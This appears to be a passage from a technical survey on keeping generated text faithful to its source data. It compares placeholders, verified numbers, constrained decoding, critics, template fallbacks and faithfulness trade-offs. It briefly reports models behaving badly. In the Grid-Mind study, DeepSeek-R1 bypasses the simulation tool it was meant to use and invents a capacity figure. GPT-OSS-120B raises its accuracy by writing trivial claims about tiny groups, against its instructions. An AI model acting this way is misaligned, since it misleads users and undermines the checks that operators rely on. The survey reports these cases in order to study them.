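The rule of three is also valid only if future sources resemble the ones in the sample. Lango and Dušek tested their programs on three further sets of triples from the 2024 GEM competition. One set is factual, one is about fictional things, and one is counterfactual, made by switching names in the factual set. Llama 3.3 was again the judge.

| Test set | Grammatical: GPT-4.1's programs | Grammatical: prompted Llama 3.3 | Additions: GPT-4.1's programs | Additions: prompted Llama 3.3 |
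|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 0.734 | 0.752 | 0.029 | 0.044 |
| GEM factual | 0.730 | 0.984 | 0.034 | 0.027 |
| GEM fictional | 0.738 | 0.937 | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| GEM counterfactual | 0.517 | 0.818 | 0.069 | 0.209 |

On counterfactual sources, the judge rated 51.7% of the programs' texts grammatical, against 81.8% for prompted Llama 3.3. The gap was already 25 percentage points on the factual set, so most of it isn't specific to switched names. Lango and Dušek report that some programs crashed on the GEM data because its dates were in a different format from WebNLG's. The agents had created all their tests from WebNLG triples, so no test contained GEM's date format.

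The counterfactual scores may also partly reflect the judge's mistakes. A program usually treats a switched name the same as the original, so the grammar of its output should change little. But both systems' scores fell by about 0.2 between the factual and counterfactual sets. The judge was told to consider only grammar, but it may have marked down grammatical sentences for being absurd.

The results for additions favour the programs more, at least on the counterfactual set, where the judge marked additions in about 21% of prompted Llama 3.3's texts and 7% of the programs' texts. A language model may replace a false statement in the source with what it learned in training, while a program has only the knowledge that someone wrote into its code. On the factual and fictional sets, though, prompted Llama 3.3 had slightly fewer additions than the programs.

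### How easily can people audit the code?

Lango and Dušek asked two software engineers, one with two years of experience and one with more than ten, to study the code that GPT-4.1 had written. They then showed the engineers 25 sources and the program's text for each, with one word in each text highlighted at random, and asked which line of code had produced the word. An answer counted as right if deleting the line made the word disappear from the text. The engineers got all 25 right and took an average of 9.6 seconds.

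The engineers also had to correct every omission that the human evaluation had found. They could run the program but had no AI assistant. All the corrections worked, and almost all took less than five minutes. They found the code fully understandable, though it contained some unused parts.

In Warczyński and colleagues' study, an experienced programmer corrected five randomly chosen hallucinations in an average of three minutes each. None of the automatic scores fell afterwards, which is some evidence that the corrections did not make other texts worse. Lango and Dušek report only that the corrected texts no longer had omissions. A change to a shared function could introduce errors in other texts, so a developer should rerun all the earlier tests after each correction.

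Both experiments began with a known text and, in most cases, a known error. Finding unknown errors means reading all the code. Warczyński and colleagues' system has about 113,000 rules, with a median length of five lines. At one minute per rule, reading them all would take about 1,900 hours, or 47 working weeks. At the same speed, reading the agents' 16 programs would take about nine hours. Lango and Dušek consider the huge number of rules a limit on how interpretable the earlier system is.

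Tracing a word should still be quick in a very large list of rules, as long as the system records which rule it used. Correcting the fault everywhere is harder, because thousands of other rules could contain the same unsupported adjective, and each would need its own correction. In a compact program, correcting one function can fix every text that uses it, but a single word may depend on several functions. The 9.6-second average comes from programs that turn a handful of triples into a sentence or two in a few steps, so it may not hold for a program that has to interpret sensor data and plan a long report.

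Such programs can become large, as Reiter found with Babytalk, the hospital project that produced BT-Nurse. The research version took about six person-years to develop and ran in one hospital. Reiter estimates that a robust commercial version would have taken around 50 person-years, and might have needed a team of ten to maintain it as drugs, sensors and computer systems changed. Language models could greatly reduce the work of writing that code, but they would also let a developer produce far more of it than people have time to read.

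## Can a neural model stay in the pipeline without inventing facts?

The rules that Llama 3 wrote for Warczyński and colleagues run without a language model. Many developers would rather use a neural model during generation, because it can handle combinations of facts that no rule covers and usually writes better prose. They then have to limit its errors, which they can do by dividing its work into stages, giving it template sentences to rewrite, having a program insert the values, restricting its choice of words, or checking the finished text. These designs differ greatly in what they guarantee.

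### Dividing the work into stages

Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Neural data-to-text generation*, built a neural version of the classical pipeline for WebNLG and compared it with end-to-end networks, which turn triples into text in one step. The pipeline has five stages:

1. A network puts the triples in order.
2. Another network divides them into sentences.
3. A third writes a template with numbered gaps for the names.
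4. A fourth fills each gap with a name, a description or a pronoun.
5. Simple rules put the verbs and articles into the right form.

They built one version of each design with a GRU, a network that reads its input one token at a time, and another with a Transformer, which can process the whole input at once. Participants rated how clearly each text expressed the data, from 1 to 7. Two of the researchers also looked for missing and extra facts in 75 texts from each system. The table includes the rule-based system FORGe for comparison.

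| System | Rating, familiar topics | Rating, new topics | Texts with every triple | Texts with extra facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, pipeline | 5.48 | 4.67 | 67% | 1% |
| GRU, end-to-end | 5.21 | 3.03 | 47% | 41% |
| Transformer, pipeline | 5.49 | 3.64 | 68% | 8% |
| Transformer, end-to-end | 5.15 | 3.81 | 39% | 53% |
| FORGe | 5.35 | 5.24 | 91% | 0% |

The pipelines added far fewer facts than the end-to-end systems. One input on a new topic has four triples about Ace Wilder, a solo singer and songwriter born in Sweden in 1982. The GRU pipeline wrote "Ace Wilder, born in Sweden, performs as Songwriter", which omits the birth year and the solo career but adds no facts. The end-to-end Transformer wrote about someone else: "Test pilot Elliot See was born in Dallas and died in St. Louis."

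Part of this advantage comes from a rule that copied names from the source, instead of generating them with the network, when they were not in the training data. The pipeline also had extra training data from people who had annotated the order, sentence divisions and templates for the WebNLG texts.

Errors build up from one stage to the next. The GRU pipeline kept every triple in 77% of cases after ordering, 73% after dividing the triples into sentences, and 67% in the final text. In about a fifth of the texts, a later stage did not follow the earlier plan. On new topics, people rated the Transformer pipeline no higher than the end-to-end Transformer.

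So separate stages don't guarantee faithful text by themselves, but they let a program compare the ordered list of triples with the source before any network writes a sentence. It's unclear how much separating the stages would help today, because these networks learned only from WebNLG, unlike the fine-tuned T5 systems that matched the human texts in 2020.

### Starting from template sentences

A system can also use templates to state the facts and a neural model only to improve the prose. *Template Guided Text Generation for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Kale and Rastogi, 2020) describes such a system for virtual assistants. A developer writes one short template for each kind of message, such as "Your ride costs $x dollars". A service usually needs 15 to 30 templates. A program fills in the relevant templates and joins them, and a small T5 network rewrites the result as natural speech.

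Kale and Rastogi compared this with the same network working directly from labels and values. They measured the share of texts in which at least one value was missing or miscopied (another meaning of "slot error rate"). In domains not in the training data, this share was 0.0% with templates and 0.7% without. In domains in the training data, it was 0.4% with templates and 1.1% without.

These differences are small, but the measure misses the templates' main benefit. In one example, the template sentence is "Antonio Bustorff acted in it". The network with templates kept "acted in", but the network without them wrote that Bustorff directed the film, probably because its training data had a label for directors but none for actors. The measure counts no error there because the name is correct. But human raters did notice a difference in the new domains. When they rated whether the texts contained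 all the information, on a scale from 1 to 3, the average was 2.55 with templates and 2.36 without.

If each template suits its value, the network receives correct sentences, but it can still change their meaning. Kasner and Dušek tried two ways of limiting this. In *Data-to-Text Generation with Iterative Text Editing* (2020), an editing network trained to merge sentences improves the template text step by step. A simple filter removes unsuitable versions, and the language model GPT-2 helps to make the result fluent. The protection against errors depends on what the filter checks. A filter that looked only for missing names and values, for example, would accept a merged sentence that kept them all but got the meaning wrong.

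*Neural Pipeline for Zero-Shot Data-to-Text Generation* (2022) divides the work among three neural modules. The first orders the template sentences, the second decides which neighbouring sentences to merge, and the third merges and rephrases them. The first module only points to existing sentences, and the second only outputs a 0 or 1 for each gap between them. Neither can write a false statement, so a developer looking for hallucinations only has to examine the third.

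The modules also never see the human-written texts in WebNLG or E2E, so they can't learn those texts' unsupported claims. They learn from 934,000 opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, each paired with a version automatically split into simple sentences. This method can introduce noise too. An entailment model rejected about a quarter of the pairs, and Kasner and Dušek made a cleaner version of the corpus without them. They report that the pipeline could not match the text quality of the best systems of the time, but that it offers a way to prevent omissions and hallucinations.

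### Letting a program insert the values

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, went further and stopped the model from writing the values at all. Their method, SymGen, has three steps:

1. The prompt gives a general language model the source as a list of named fields, such as *visitor.city*.
2. The model writes the text with field names in double curly brackets wherever a value belongs.
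3. A program replaces each field name with its value from the source.

The result is like a template that the model wrote for a single source. The model can also write a calculation, such as the sum of a team's points in the first two quarters, and the program works it out. If the model names a field that doesn't exist, the word "undefined" appears in the text, which at least makes the error easy to detect. This happened in at most 4% of the texts in each test on biographies and basketball reports.

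To see what this gains, suppose that a report contains 20 values and that a model copies each one correctly with a probability of 0.995, independently of the others. The chance that it copies all of them correctly is

0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.905

Although the model copies 99.5% of values correctly, about one report in ten has a miscopied value. Placeholders eliminate these errors, but the model still has to choose the right field.

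Three of the researchers checked the references in reports on 20 RotoWire games. GPT-3.5 chose the right field 99.77% of the time and GPT-4 99.52%. With GPT-4's accuracy, the chance that all 20 fields are right is

0.9952²⁰ ≈ 0.908

A model that writes the values itself runs both risks, so its chance of a report without errors is about 0.905 × 0.908 = 0.82. On these assumptions, placeholders raise the share of reports with all 20 values correct from 82% to 91%. The calculation is a rough guide, partly because the three annotators agreed with each other only 97.8% of the time, so they can't have measured an error rate below 0.5% very precisely.

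The words around the values can also be wrong. In the Netflix example, where the profit was 80 cents and the forecast 79, a model might write:

```
Netflix earned {{profit}} cents per share, which missed the forecast of {{forecast}} cents.
```

The program inserts 80 and 79 correctly, but the sentence is still false because the profit beat the forecast. If the model swaps the two field names, the report says that Netflix earned 79 cents, a number that is in the source but is the forecast.

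SymGen also makes reports easier to check, since a reader can hover over a number to see which field it came from. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to check basketball reports, some of which contained a deliberately wrong field reference. People with this feature took 20% less time and felt 5% more confident in their answers, but they were no better at detecting errors.

### Marking the numbers that pass a check

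A program can also check the numbers that the model writes, rather than insert them itself. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes one such method from the World Bank. The source is a set of claims, each with an identifier, a value, a unit, and the indicator, country and year it refers to. The model attaches a claim's identifier to each number. Before the text appears on screen, the program that displays it compares each number with its claim and marks the number as verified if they match. Other numbers appear without the mark or with a warning. The model can't fake the mark by writing "verified", because the display program adds it.

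Solatorio proves that every marked number matches some claim under the chosen rule. How much this guarantees depends on the rule. One claim gives the Philippines' GDP growth in 2024 as 5.7%. If the rule allows rounding to the nearest whole number, 6% passes, but so does 6.4%, because the formula rounds both numbers before comparing them.

The program also doesn't read the rest of the sentence. If the model wrote that inflation in the Philippines was 5.7% but attached the identifier for the claim about GDP growth, the number would still get its mark. Solatorio acknowledges that the method covers only numbers and that readers may take a mark to mean the whole statement is correct. The method also depends on the model attaching identifiers, because a number without one appears unmarked whether it is right or wrong.

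A model may bypass such a system. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an assistant for engineers who assess new connections to an electricity grid. The language model is supposed to get every figure from simulation software. But when DeepSeek-R1 was asked how much power one point in the grid could take, it answered "approximately 127 MW" without running the simulation. The verified limit was 3.9 MW. The developers added three layers of protection, including a check of the finished answer, and then detected no unsupported numbers in the answers to their test prompts. They state that this is not a formal guarantee.

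Under a stricter rule, the program can reject any text that contains a digit outside a placeholder. The model could still write "a dozen" or "doubled", so the rule would also need a list of number words.

### Restricting the choice of words

Constrained decoding works inside the generator and blocks certain tokens as it writes. Balakrishnan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Decoding for Neural NLG from Compositional Representations in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, used it for weather reports and restaurant descriptions. Their source is a tree of labels. For example, a "contrast" label may contain two statements, that a town will have no snow and that it will have heavy rain. The network writes the same labels in its output, around the words that express them, and a program enforces two rules:

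- The network may open a label only if the source has it at that point in the tree and the text hasn't used it yet.
- The network may close a label only once it has covered everything under it.

The system removes the labels before anyone reads the text. The table shows the percentage of texts that people judged correct, both for all test inputs and for a subset that Balakrishnan and colleagues expected to be harder.

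| System | Restaurants: all | Restaurants: subset | Weather: all | Weather: subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list of facts | 63.9 | 30.9 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| Tree of labels | 83.9 | 54.4 | 87.6 | 86.0 |
| Tree with constrained decoding | 85.9 | 66.1 | 91.8 | 93.4 |

Most of the overall gain comes from giving the network a better source. The constraints add only 2 to 4 points on the full test sets, but 7 to 12 on the subsets.

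The rules guarantee correct labels but not correct wording. The network sometimes wrote about a forbidden fact without opening a label for it. It could also open the right label and put the wrong words inside. For about 1.5% of the weather inputs, it produced no valid text and usually got stuck on repetitions such as "will be be be". Balakrishnan and colleagues left these inputs out of their comparisons. If they count as failures, the 91.8% for weather falls to about 90%.

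Tighter restrictions can remove the remaining errors on a simple task. *How to Make Neural Natural Language Generation as Reliable as Templates* (2020) describes a network trained on data that let developers restrict its output to reliable wordings. The network scored 100% for semantic accuracy on E2E, the same as a template system. But E2E has only eight attributes, and listing reliable wordings for a basketball report would be much harder.

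### Steering with a critic

A critic is a second network that estimates whether the text so far matches the source. It makes some words less likely but doesn't forbid any. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, added one to a BART network that they had fine-tuned on WebNLG. At each step, the system takes the five words that BART considers most likely and gives each word *w* the score

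ln P(w | source, text so far) + λ ln P(match | source, text so far, w)

BART supplies the first probability, and the critic supplies the second. The system writes the word with the highest score. The number λ controls how much the critic affects the score, and Lango and Dušek used 0.25 for WebNLG.

Suppose the source gives a person's profession but not their nationality, and the text so far ends in "a". BART gives "french" a probability of 0.5 and "writer" 0.3, while the critic gives a 0.05 probability that the text matches the source with "french" and 0.95 with "writer". Without logarithms, the scores are 0.5 × 0.05^0.25 = 0.24 and 0.3 × 0.95^0.25 = 0.30, so the system writes "writer". But if BART's probabilities were 0.7 and 0.2, the scores would be 0.33 and 0.20, and the system would write the unsupported "french".

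Lango and Dušek trained the critic using the beginnings of reference texts as examples of a match. They made mismatches by replacing the last word with a random word from another text. Experts checked 100 texts from each system. The share with major hallucinations fell from 40% to 30%, and the share with omissions fell from 25% to 20%. For sources with at least five triples, the share with major hallucinations fell by 20 percentage points.

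This critic was right about 97% of the time on test examples of the kind it was trained on, yet nearly a third of the texts still had a major hallucination. A random word is probably much easier to recognise as wrong than a plausible one chosen by BART. But when Lango and Dušek used BART's likely words as the mismatches, the critic helped less, and 37% of the texts had major hallucinations. This may be because some of BART's words were correct alternatives, so labelling them all as mismatches gave the critic incorrect training examples.

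A better generator helps more than this critic does. In a later study of agents, Lango and Dušek report the same 40% for BART and 5% for prompted Llama 3.3.

### Checking the text and falling back to a template

A developer can also let the model write freely, check the result, and use a template if the text fails. *Generate, Filter, and Rank* (2019) argues for this in customer products, where occasional bad answers matter more than average quality. If a generated forecast is incoherent, the assistant can write "Here's your weather forecast" and show the data on a card.

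Two papers from Facebook explain how its developers applied this idea. *Best Practices for Data-Efficient Modeling in NLG* (Arun, Batra and colleagues, 2020) describes a production system that compared the labels in the generated text with those in the source, as in constrained decoding, and used a template if they didn't match. In the developers' experience, texts that failed this check were always wrong, but some that passed were also unacceptable.

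The check works only if the network writes labels, which make the output longer and slower to generate. In *Getting to Production with Few-shot Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), Heidari, Einolghozati and colleagues removed the labels and trained a classifier to recognise incorrect texts. They had only a few hundred human-annotated examples for the weather domain, so they produced the incorrect training texts automatically.

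They tested two classifiers on 493 deliberately difficult weather texts, 83 of which were wrong. Both were set to accept about 95% of the correct texts. The number of texts in each group can be calculated from the rates they published.

| Classifier | Time per text | Wrong texts caught | Wrong texts accepted | Correct texts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 8 ms | 34 | 49 | 21 |
| RoBERTa | 100 ms | 45 | 38 | 21 |

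The faster classifier missed more than half of the wrong texts. Speed matters because Heidari and colleagues considered 100 milliseconds a reasonable limit for the whole system. Their more thorough check, in which a large network tries to reconstruct the source from the text, was too slow for production.

On more realistic inputs, 97.8% of the generated texts were correct and grammatical before the check and 98.8% after it. The check nearly halved the number of faulty texts, from 22 in 1,000 to 12, but the final error rate is low mainly because the generator was already good on these inputs.

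A user whose forecast fails the check gets a faithful fallback text, but it has less information. Heidari and colleagues considered weather too complex to write good templates for every combination of facts, so their fallback templates give only simplified content. A system could try to repair the text first, but when a language model revised WebNLG texts using XQDT's lists of errors, the scores barely changed.

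### From guarantees to probabilities

The table ranks the designs by how much they guarantee, from strongest to weakest.

| Design | What is guaranteed | What is only likely |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check with a template fallback | Every text passes the check or comes from a template | Anything the check doesn't cover |
| Placeholders | Every inserted value is in the source or calculated from it | The right field or calculation, and true wording around it |
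| Constrained decoding with labels | The labels match the source | The words match the labels |
| Templates with neural rewriting | The model receives the right facts | The rewritten text keeps their meaning |
| Separate neural stages | Nothing, unless a program checks between stages | Each stage preserves the facts |
| Classifier with a template fallback | Rejected texts never reach the reader | The classifier rejects the wrong texts |
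| Critic | Nothing | Unsupported words lose to supported ones |

The design with an exact check ranks first because a developer can keep extending the check, for example by adding the rule against digits outside placeholders or by requiring every field that the text must report. The same design ranks almost last if a trained classifier replaces the exact check.

A stronger guarantee doesn't always mean fewer errors in practice. Kale and Rastogi used neural rewriting, which guarantees little, and found wrong or missing values in only 0.4% of their texts on one dataset and 1.9% on another. With constrained decoding, which guarantees more, people judged 8% of the weather texts incorrect. The tasks and measures are too different to show which design is more accurate. Most of these results also come from older networks. A current model would probably choose fields and rewrite sentences more reliably,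 but it would still offer no guarantee about the parts of the text that a program doesn't control.

Developers can combine designs to give the program more control. For the Netflix report, a program could compare the profit with the forecast and add a field called *outcome* with the value "beat". The model would then insert the verb with a placeholder, as it does the numbers, and an exact check could reject any report without that field. This would prevent the model from writing "missed" by mistake, but it could still write "failed to" before the placeholder.

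## Does more faithful text have to say less or read worse?

The fallback forecasts in Heidari and colleagues' system are faithful, but they contain less information than the neural ones. Whether making a system more faithful has a downside like this depends on the ability in question. The table uses the airport example, whose source gives the city, state, elevation and a runway length of 2,195 metres.

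| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Fluency | Writing one natural sentence instead of four stiff ones |
| Coverage | Including the runway |
| Variety of wording | Describing the next airport in different words |
| Range of domains | Describing a phone or a hockey game without new rules |
| Inference | Stating that the runway is more than two kilometres long |

A system can do well on some of these and badly on others. Filippova points out that a handful of templates could produce fluent and faithful sentences from WikiBio's infoboxes, but the sentences would leave a lot out.

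### The trade-off frontier

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The trade-off frontier is the set of systems that no other system dominates. Filippova's study, in which people rated sentences about 200 infoboxes, gives an example.

| System | Infobox cells covered | Fully faithful | Fully or mostly faithful | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
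| 2018 network with the highest BLEU | 4.7 | 41% | 55% | 89% |
| Ordinary network | 4.5 | 51% | 67% | 90% |
| Tags from the two-network comparison | 4.5 | 66% | 80% | 96% |
| Tags from word overlap | 4.3 | 76% | 82% | 93% |
| Confident decoding | 4.1 | 68% | 92% | 95% |

Three systems form the frontier between coverage and the share of fully faithful sentences, and along it faithfulness rises as coverage falls. Of the three, the 2018 network has the highest coverage and the lowest share of faithful sentences. The network with two-network tags covers a little less and is much more faithful. The one with word-overlap tags covers less still and is the most faithful.

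Adding two-network tags to the ordinary network raised faithfulness by 15 points with no loss of coverage, so it shifted the frontier between the two. Switching from two-network tags to word-overlap tags raised faithfulness by another 10 points but reduced coverage by 0.2 cells per sentence, which is movement along the frontier.

Confident decoding is inside the frontier because the word-overlap system beats it on both axes. But if the vertical axis also counts mostly faithful sentences, confident decoding becomes the highest point on the plot and joins the frontier. Raters often chose "mostly faithful" for reasonable inferences, so the shape of a frontier depends partly on how strictly people define faithfulness.

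Filippova also trained a network on only the cleanest fifth of the data. Its PARENT precision was barely higher than the ordinary network's (76.3 against 75.9), but its recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7. The tags worked better because the network could still learn from the noisy examples. *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (2023) later applied the same idea to knowledge graphs, using BARTScore to estimate the noise.

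### Turning up a control

Confident decoding is the work of Tian and colleagues, who built it on their attention score A_t. A low attention score is harmless for a word such as "born", so they combined the score with a language model that has learned common sentence patterns:

C_t = A_t + (1 − A_t) × P_B(y_t)

P_B(y_t) is the probability that this language model gives to the word y_t after the preceding words. Suppose "born" and "attorney" both have an attention score of 0.3, and the language model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05. Their confidence scores are 0.93 and 0.34, so only "attorney" looks suspicious.

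During training, the system samples words with higher confidence scores from each reference and learns mainly from those. A developer can also set a confidence threshold for generation. The system replaces any word that scores below it with a blank, then deletes the blanks at the end. A separate setting favours longer sentences. Tian and colleagues had people rate 500 WikiBio sentences from each version.

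| System | Faithful | Coverage | Fluent | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying network | 79.6% | 39.4% | 93.6% | 19.1 |
| Copying network with confidence scores | 86.8% | 37.8% | 94.6% | 17.0 |
| Transformer-based network | 75.6% | 38.4% | 95.2% | 20.1 |
| With confidence scores, threshold 0.5 | 79.4% | 38.7% | 97.0% | 19.3 |
| Threshold 0.8 | 84.8% | 38.7% | 89.6% | 18.7 |
| Threshold 0.8, favouring longer sentences | 80.8% | 40.2% | 85.4% | 21.4 |

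Adding confidence scores to the copying network removed about a third of the unfaithful sentences. Sentences became 11% shorter, but coverage fell by only 4% of its earlier value, so much of the missing text probably had no support in the infobox. For Frank Lino, the new system stops after "is an American" and leaves out only the invented career as a defence attorney.

The trade-off is clearer for the Transformer-based network. A threshold of 0.5 improved all three ratings slightly, though chance could explain the gains. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increased faithfulness by 5.4 points but reduced fluency by 7.4 points, probably because deleting words can leave gaps in a sentence. Favouring longer sentences then recovered some coverage but lowered both faithfulness and fluency by about four points.

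### Copying and rewording

A summariser can copy phrases from an article or express the content in new words. *FEQA* (2020) reports that factual errors become more frequent as summaries reword more, so a developer could raise a faithfulness score just by making the system copy more.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, devised a way to detect this. They sorted training examples by the share of the summary's words that came from the article, split them into four groups, and fine-tuned a BART network on each group. On Gigaword, a dataset of news headlines, the four networks copied 50%, 61%, 74% and 87% of their words and received faithfulness ratings of 71.8%, 79.5%, 86.7% and 89.2%, respectively.

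These four points form a curve showing how much faithfulness a system can gain by copying alone. Ladhak and colleagues call a system's height above the curve its effective faithfulness. The last column of the table gives estimates of this height, based on straight lines between the four points.

| System | Words copied | Faithful | Distance from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | −3.8 |
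| Loss truncation, which drops training examples with a high loss | 79.6% | 87.2% | −0.6 |
| Training only on words that a factuality detector accepts | 78.2% | 86.3% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | +2.5 |

The selector takes one summary from each of the four networks and, among those a trained checker accepts, picks the one that copies least. The summaries it picked copied less than ordinary BART's and were slightly more faithful.

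Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the two earlier methods improved faithfulness mainly by copying more. Their Gigaword curve doesn't support this well. Loss truncation copied about three points more than ordinary BART. On the curve, that much extra copying raises faithfulness by only 0.6 points, but loss truncation raised it by 3.8. The method helped, but a developer could have done as well by training on one quarter of the data. Each rating comes from only 200 articles, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

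They also tested a perfect selector, which used people's judgements to choose the least copied summary that was faithful. It reached 98% faithfulness while copying only 64% of its words. The same judgements were used to choose and score the summaries, so 98% is an overestimate. But for nearly every article, at least one of the four networks had written a summary that people judged faithful, so a better automatic checker could have reduced the trade-off without any improvement in the networks.

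### Has anyone broken the trade-off?

Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, claim to have done so. They studied conversations in which a language model has to use a short passage of knowledge. By expressiveness they mean engaging with the other person, working the knowledge in naturally and varying the wording. Their method, CoDe, chooses each word in three steps:

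1. The model scores the possible next words twice, with the passage and without it.
2. CoDe adds the two scores, with weight α for the one with the passage and 1 − α for the other. The weight α increases when the model is more confident with the passage, or when the two sets of probabilities disagree. With the published settings, α is 0.75 if the two are identical.
3. Among the four best words, CoDe favours those that are closely related to words in the passage, according to the model's internal representations and attention.

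In one example, the passage gives Michael Jordan's career as 15 seasons, but the model leans towards 14. The third step changes the choice to 15.

The table shows results for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. A trained judge model classified the replies as faithful or unfaithful. The variety score is based on how many different word sequences the replies contain.

| Method | Faithful | Variety | Creative use of the passage |
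|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely word | 86.9 | 31.4 | 30.0 |
| Random choice among the 50 likeliest words | 75.3 | 36.2 | 34.5 |
| Amplifying the passage's influence | 90.4 | 29.2 | 21.7 |
| CoDe | 90.8 | 35.6 | 29.9 |
| CoDe without the third step | 85.5 | 35.6 | 33.9 |

Text can become more faithful without becoming less varied. On all six models that Yang and colleagues tested, CoDe produced more faithful and more varied text than always choosing the most likely word. Its text was about as varied as text produced by random choice.

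In creative use of the passage, CoDe scored below random choice on all six models and below choosing the most likely word on four. The method's third step also raises faithfulness by 5.3 points but lowers creativity by 4.0 points, as the last two rows show.

The creativity score is a poor measure, though. It divides the share of the reply's words that match the passage by the square root of a quantity that grows with the length of the matching phrases. A 20-word reply that copies one run of 12 words from the passage scores 22 out of 100, and one that copies four separate runs of three words scores 45. But a 20-word reply that ignores the passage and shares only five scattered words with it, such as "the" and "is", scores 50. Random choice may get high scores partly because its replies use less of the passage. Human judgments are better evidence for the claim. In a sample of 200 conversations,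 annotators preferred CoDe to choosing the most likely word for both creativity and naturalness.

In another of the published examples, the more faithful response doesn't answer the user's question, a drawback that none of these scores measures. The user asks for Madonna's most famous songs, but the passage names only albums. CoDe lists four albums and asks which song the user likes most. The ordinary method mentions "Material Girl", which answers the question but isn't in the passage.

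### Statements that no cell contains

Inference is a harder case. If a table lists the points of each basketball player, no cell says that most players scored more than ten. The statement may still be faithful, and a simple query can check it:

```
count(players with points > 10) > count(players) / 2
```

*Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) made such statements a research task, now called logical table-to-text generation. Its dataset, LogicNLG, has about 37,000 sentences on 7,392 Wikipedia tables. In one table, Colombia has one gold medal, three silver and no bronze. "Colombia has 4 medals in total" is true, but a program that extracts facts and looks them up would find no 4 in Colombia's row and mark it as an error.

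These sentences are also hard to write from left to right. In "Colombia has 2 more silver medals than Canada", the generator has to write "2" before it has written "silver medals" or "Canada". Chen and colleagues found that two training methods meant to improve accuracy did so but made the text less fluent. Drafting a template first and then filling in the details improved accuracy somewhat and kept the text fluent.

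Later systems worked out the logic before the wording. *Logic2Text* (2020) pairs 10,753 descriptions with their logical forms, so that a generator can start from a formal statement. *LoFT* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2023) used a program to create queries that are true of the table, a BART network to put each query into words, and a classifier to remove doubtful sentences. Four experts judged 250 sentences from each of three systems.

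| System | Faithful | Fluent | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEVTC, the most varied earlier system | 63.5% | 86.5% | 73.7 |
| R2D2, the most faithful earlier system | 71.5% | 90.0% | 60.1 |
| LoFT | 75.0% | 88.0% | 79.5 |

LoFT's sentences were much more varied than R2D2's, and the small differences in faithfulness and fluency between the two could be due to chance. LoFT was also clearly more faithful than DEVTC. But a quarter of its sentences were still unfaithful even though every query was true, so the network must have changed the meaning when it put the queries into words.

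### How often are quantified statements true?

Eida and colleagues returned to the problem in September 2026 with newer models and statements containing words such as "all", "some", "no" and "most". The first three, like "most", have exact definitions. "All" means that every member of the group has the stated property, "some" means that at least one does, and "no" means that none does.

Describing one table, GPT-OSS-120B wrote that most patients older than 60 have cholesterol above 200. Three of the six patients over 60 do, which is exactly half, so the statement is false, though the columns and values it mentions are all real. The model had written a Python program to test the statement, and the program correctly rejected it.

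Each model wrote 20 statements per table. People also checked the statements for 30 tables from each model.

| Model | True according to the programs | True according to people | Kinds of quantified statement used | Columns mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 56.3% | 90.0% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.3% | 75.3% | 99.1% | 94.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.3% | 92.3% | 75.4% | 90.9% |
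| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.8% | 96.5% | 95.6% | 95.6% |

Greater accuracy did not require a narrower range of statements, since GPT-OSS-120B beat GPT-OSS-20B on every measure. Comparing only the middle two models would suggest a trade-off, because GPT-OSS-20B was the more accurate of the two but relied heavily on "all" statements.

Of the 2,400 statements that people checked, the programs rejected 172 true ones and accepted 39 false ones. Some programs, for instance, tested "most" as if it meant "all". If a developer published only the statements that pass, the share of true statements would rise from 80% to 98%, but a quarter of all statements would be lost, including 9% of the true ones.

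The results probably make the models look somewhat better than they are. The tables were small and artificial, and each model's results leave out between 5 and 22 of the 100 tables because the model failed to produce usable statements or a working program for them. Each model also tested its own statements, so the same misunderstanding could affect both a statement and its test.

A model can also make true statements by choosing trivial ones. For the table of patients, GPT-OSS-120B wrote that all patients with a diastolic blood pressure of 91 are non-smokers, but only one patient has that reading. Eight of its 20 statements make a general claim about a group of one or two people, although it was instructed to avoid such narrow conditions. None of the scores in the table penalises such claims.

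### Which abilities pay the price?

The case for a trade-off is strongest when the system stays the same. Suppose a model has ten facts to report, and its probability of getting each one right is 0.99 for seven of them and 0.7 for the other three. If it reports all ten, the chance that the text has no errors is 32%. If it leaves out the three difficult facts, the chance is 93%. Any system that can tell which of its claims are doubtful can reduce errors by leaving them out, but this always reduces coverage.

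The case against a trade-off comes from comparing different systems. A better model that reports each of ten facts correctly with a probability of 0.99 has about a 90% chance of producing an error-free text without leaving any of them out. At any given level of skill, including more facts therefore makes an error more likely, but this effect shrinks as models improve.

There seems to be no lasting trade-off between faithfulness and fluency. In the 2020 WebNLG competition, the best fine-tuned networks matched the rule-based systems on faithfulness and wrote better prose. The losses in Tian and colleagues' experiment came from a crude control that deleted words. But the remaining errors can be harder to notice in more fluent text. In Merimi and colleagues' manual check, 40% of GPT-2's texts went off topic, which is easy to see. The fine-tuned LLaDA stayed on topic more often, but it swapped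 a name or another detail in 40% of its texts.

Faithful text has less varied wording if the only way to be faithful is to copy, as on Ladhak and colleagues' curve. The results for LoFT and CoDe suggest that better methods can avoid much of this loss. Faithfulness restricts the range of domains mainly when it relies on hand-written rules. Chen and colleagues considered a rule-based system infeasible for LogicNLG because its tables have so many different kinds of columns. Programs written by language models reduce the work, but someone still has to create and test them for each new kind of source.

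For inference, an executable check lets a system say more than the cells do and remain faithful, provided that the words have exact definitions.

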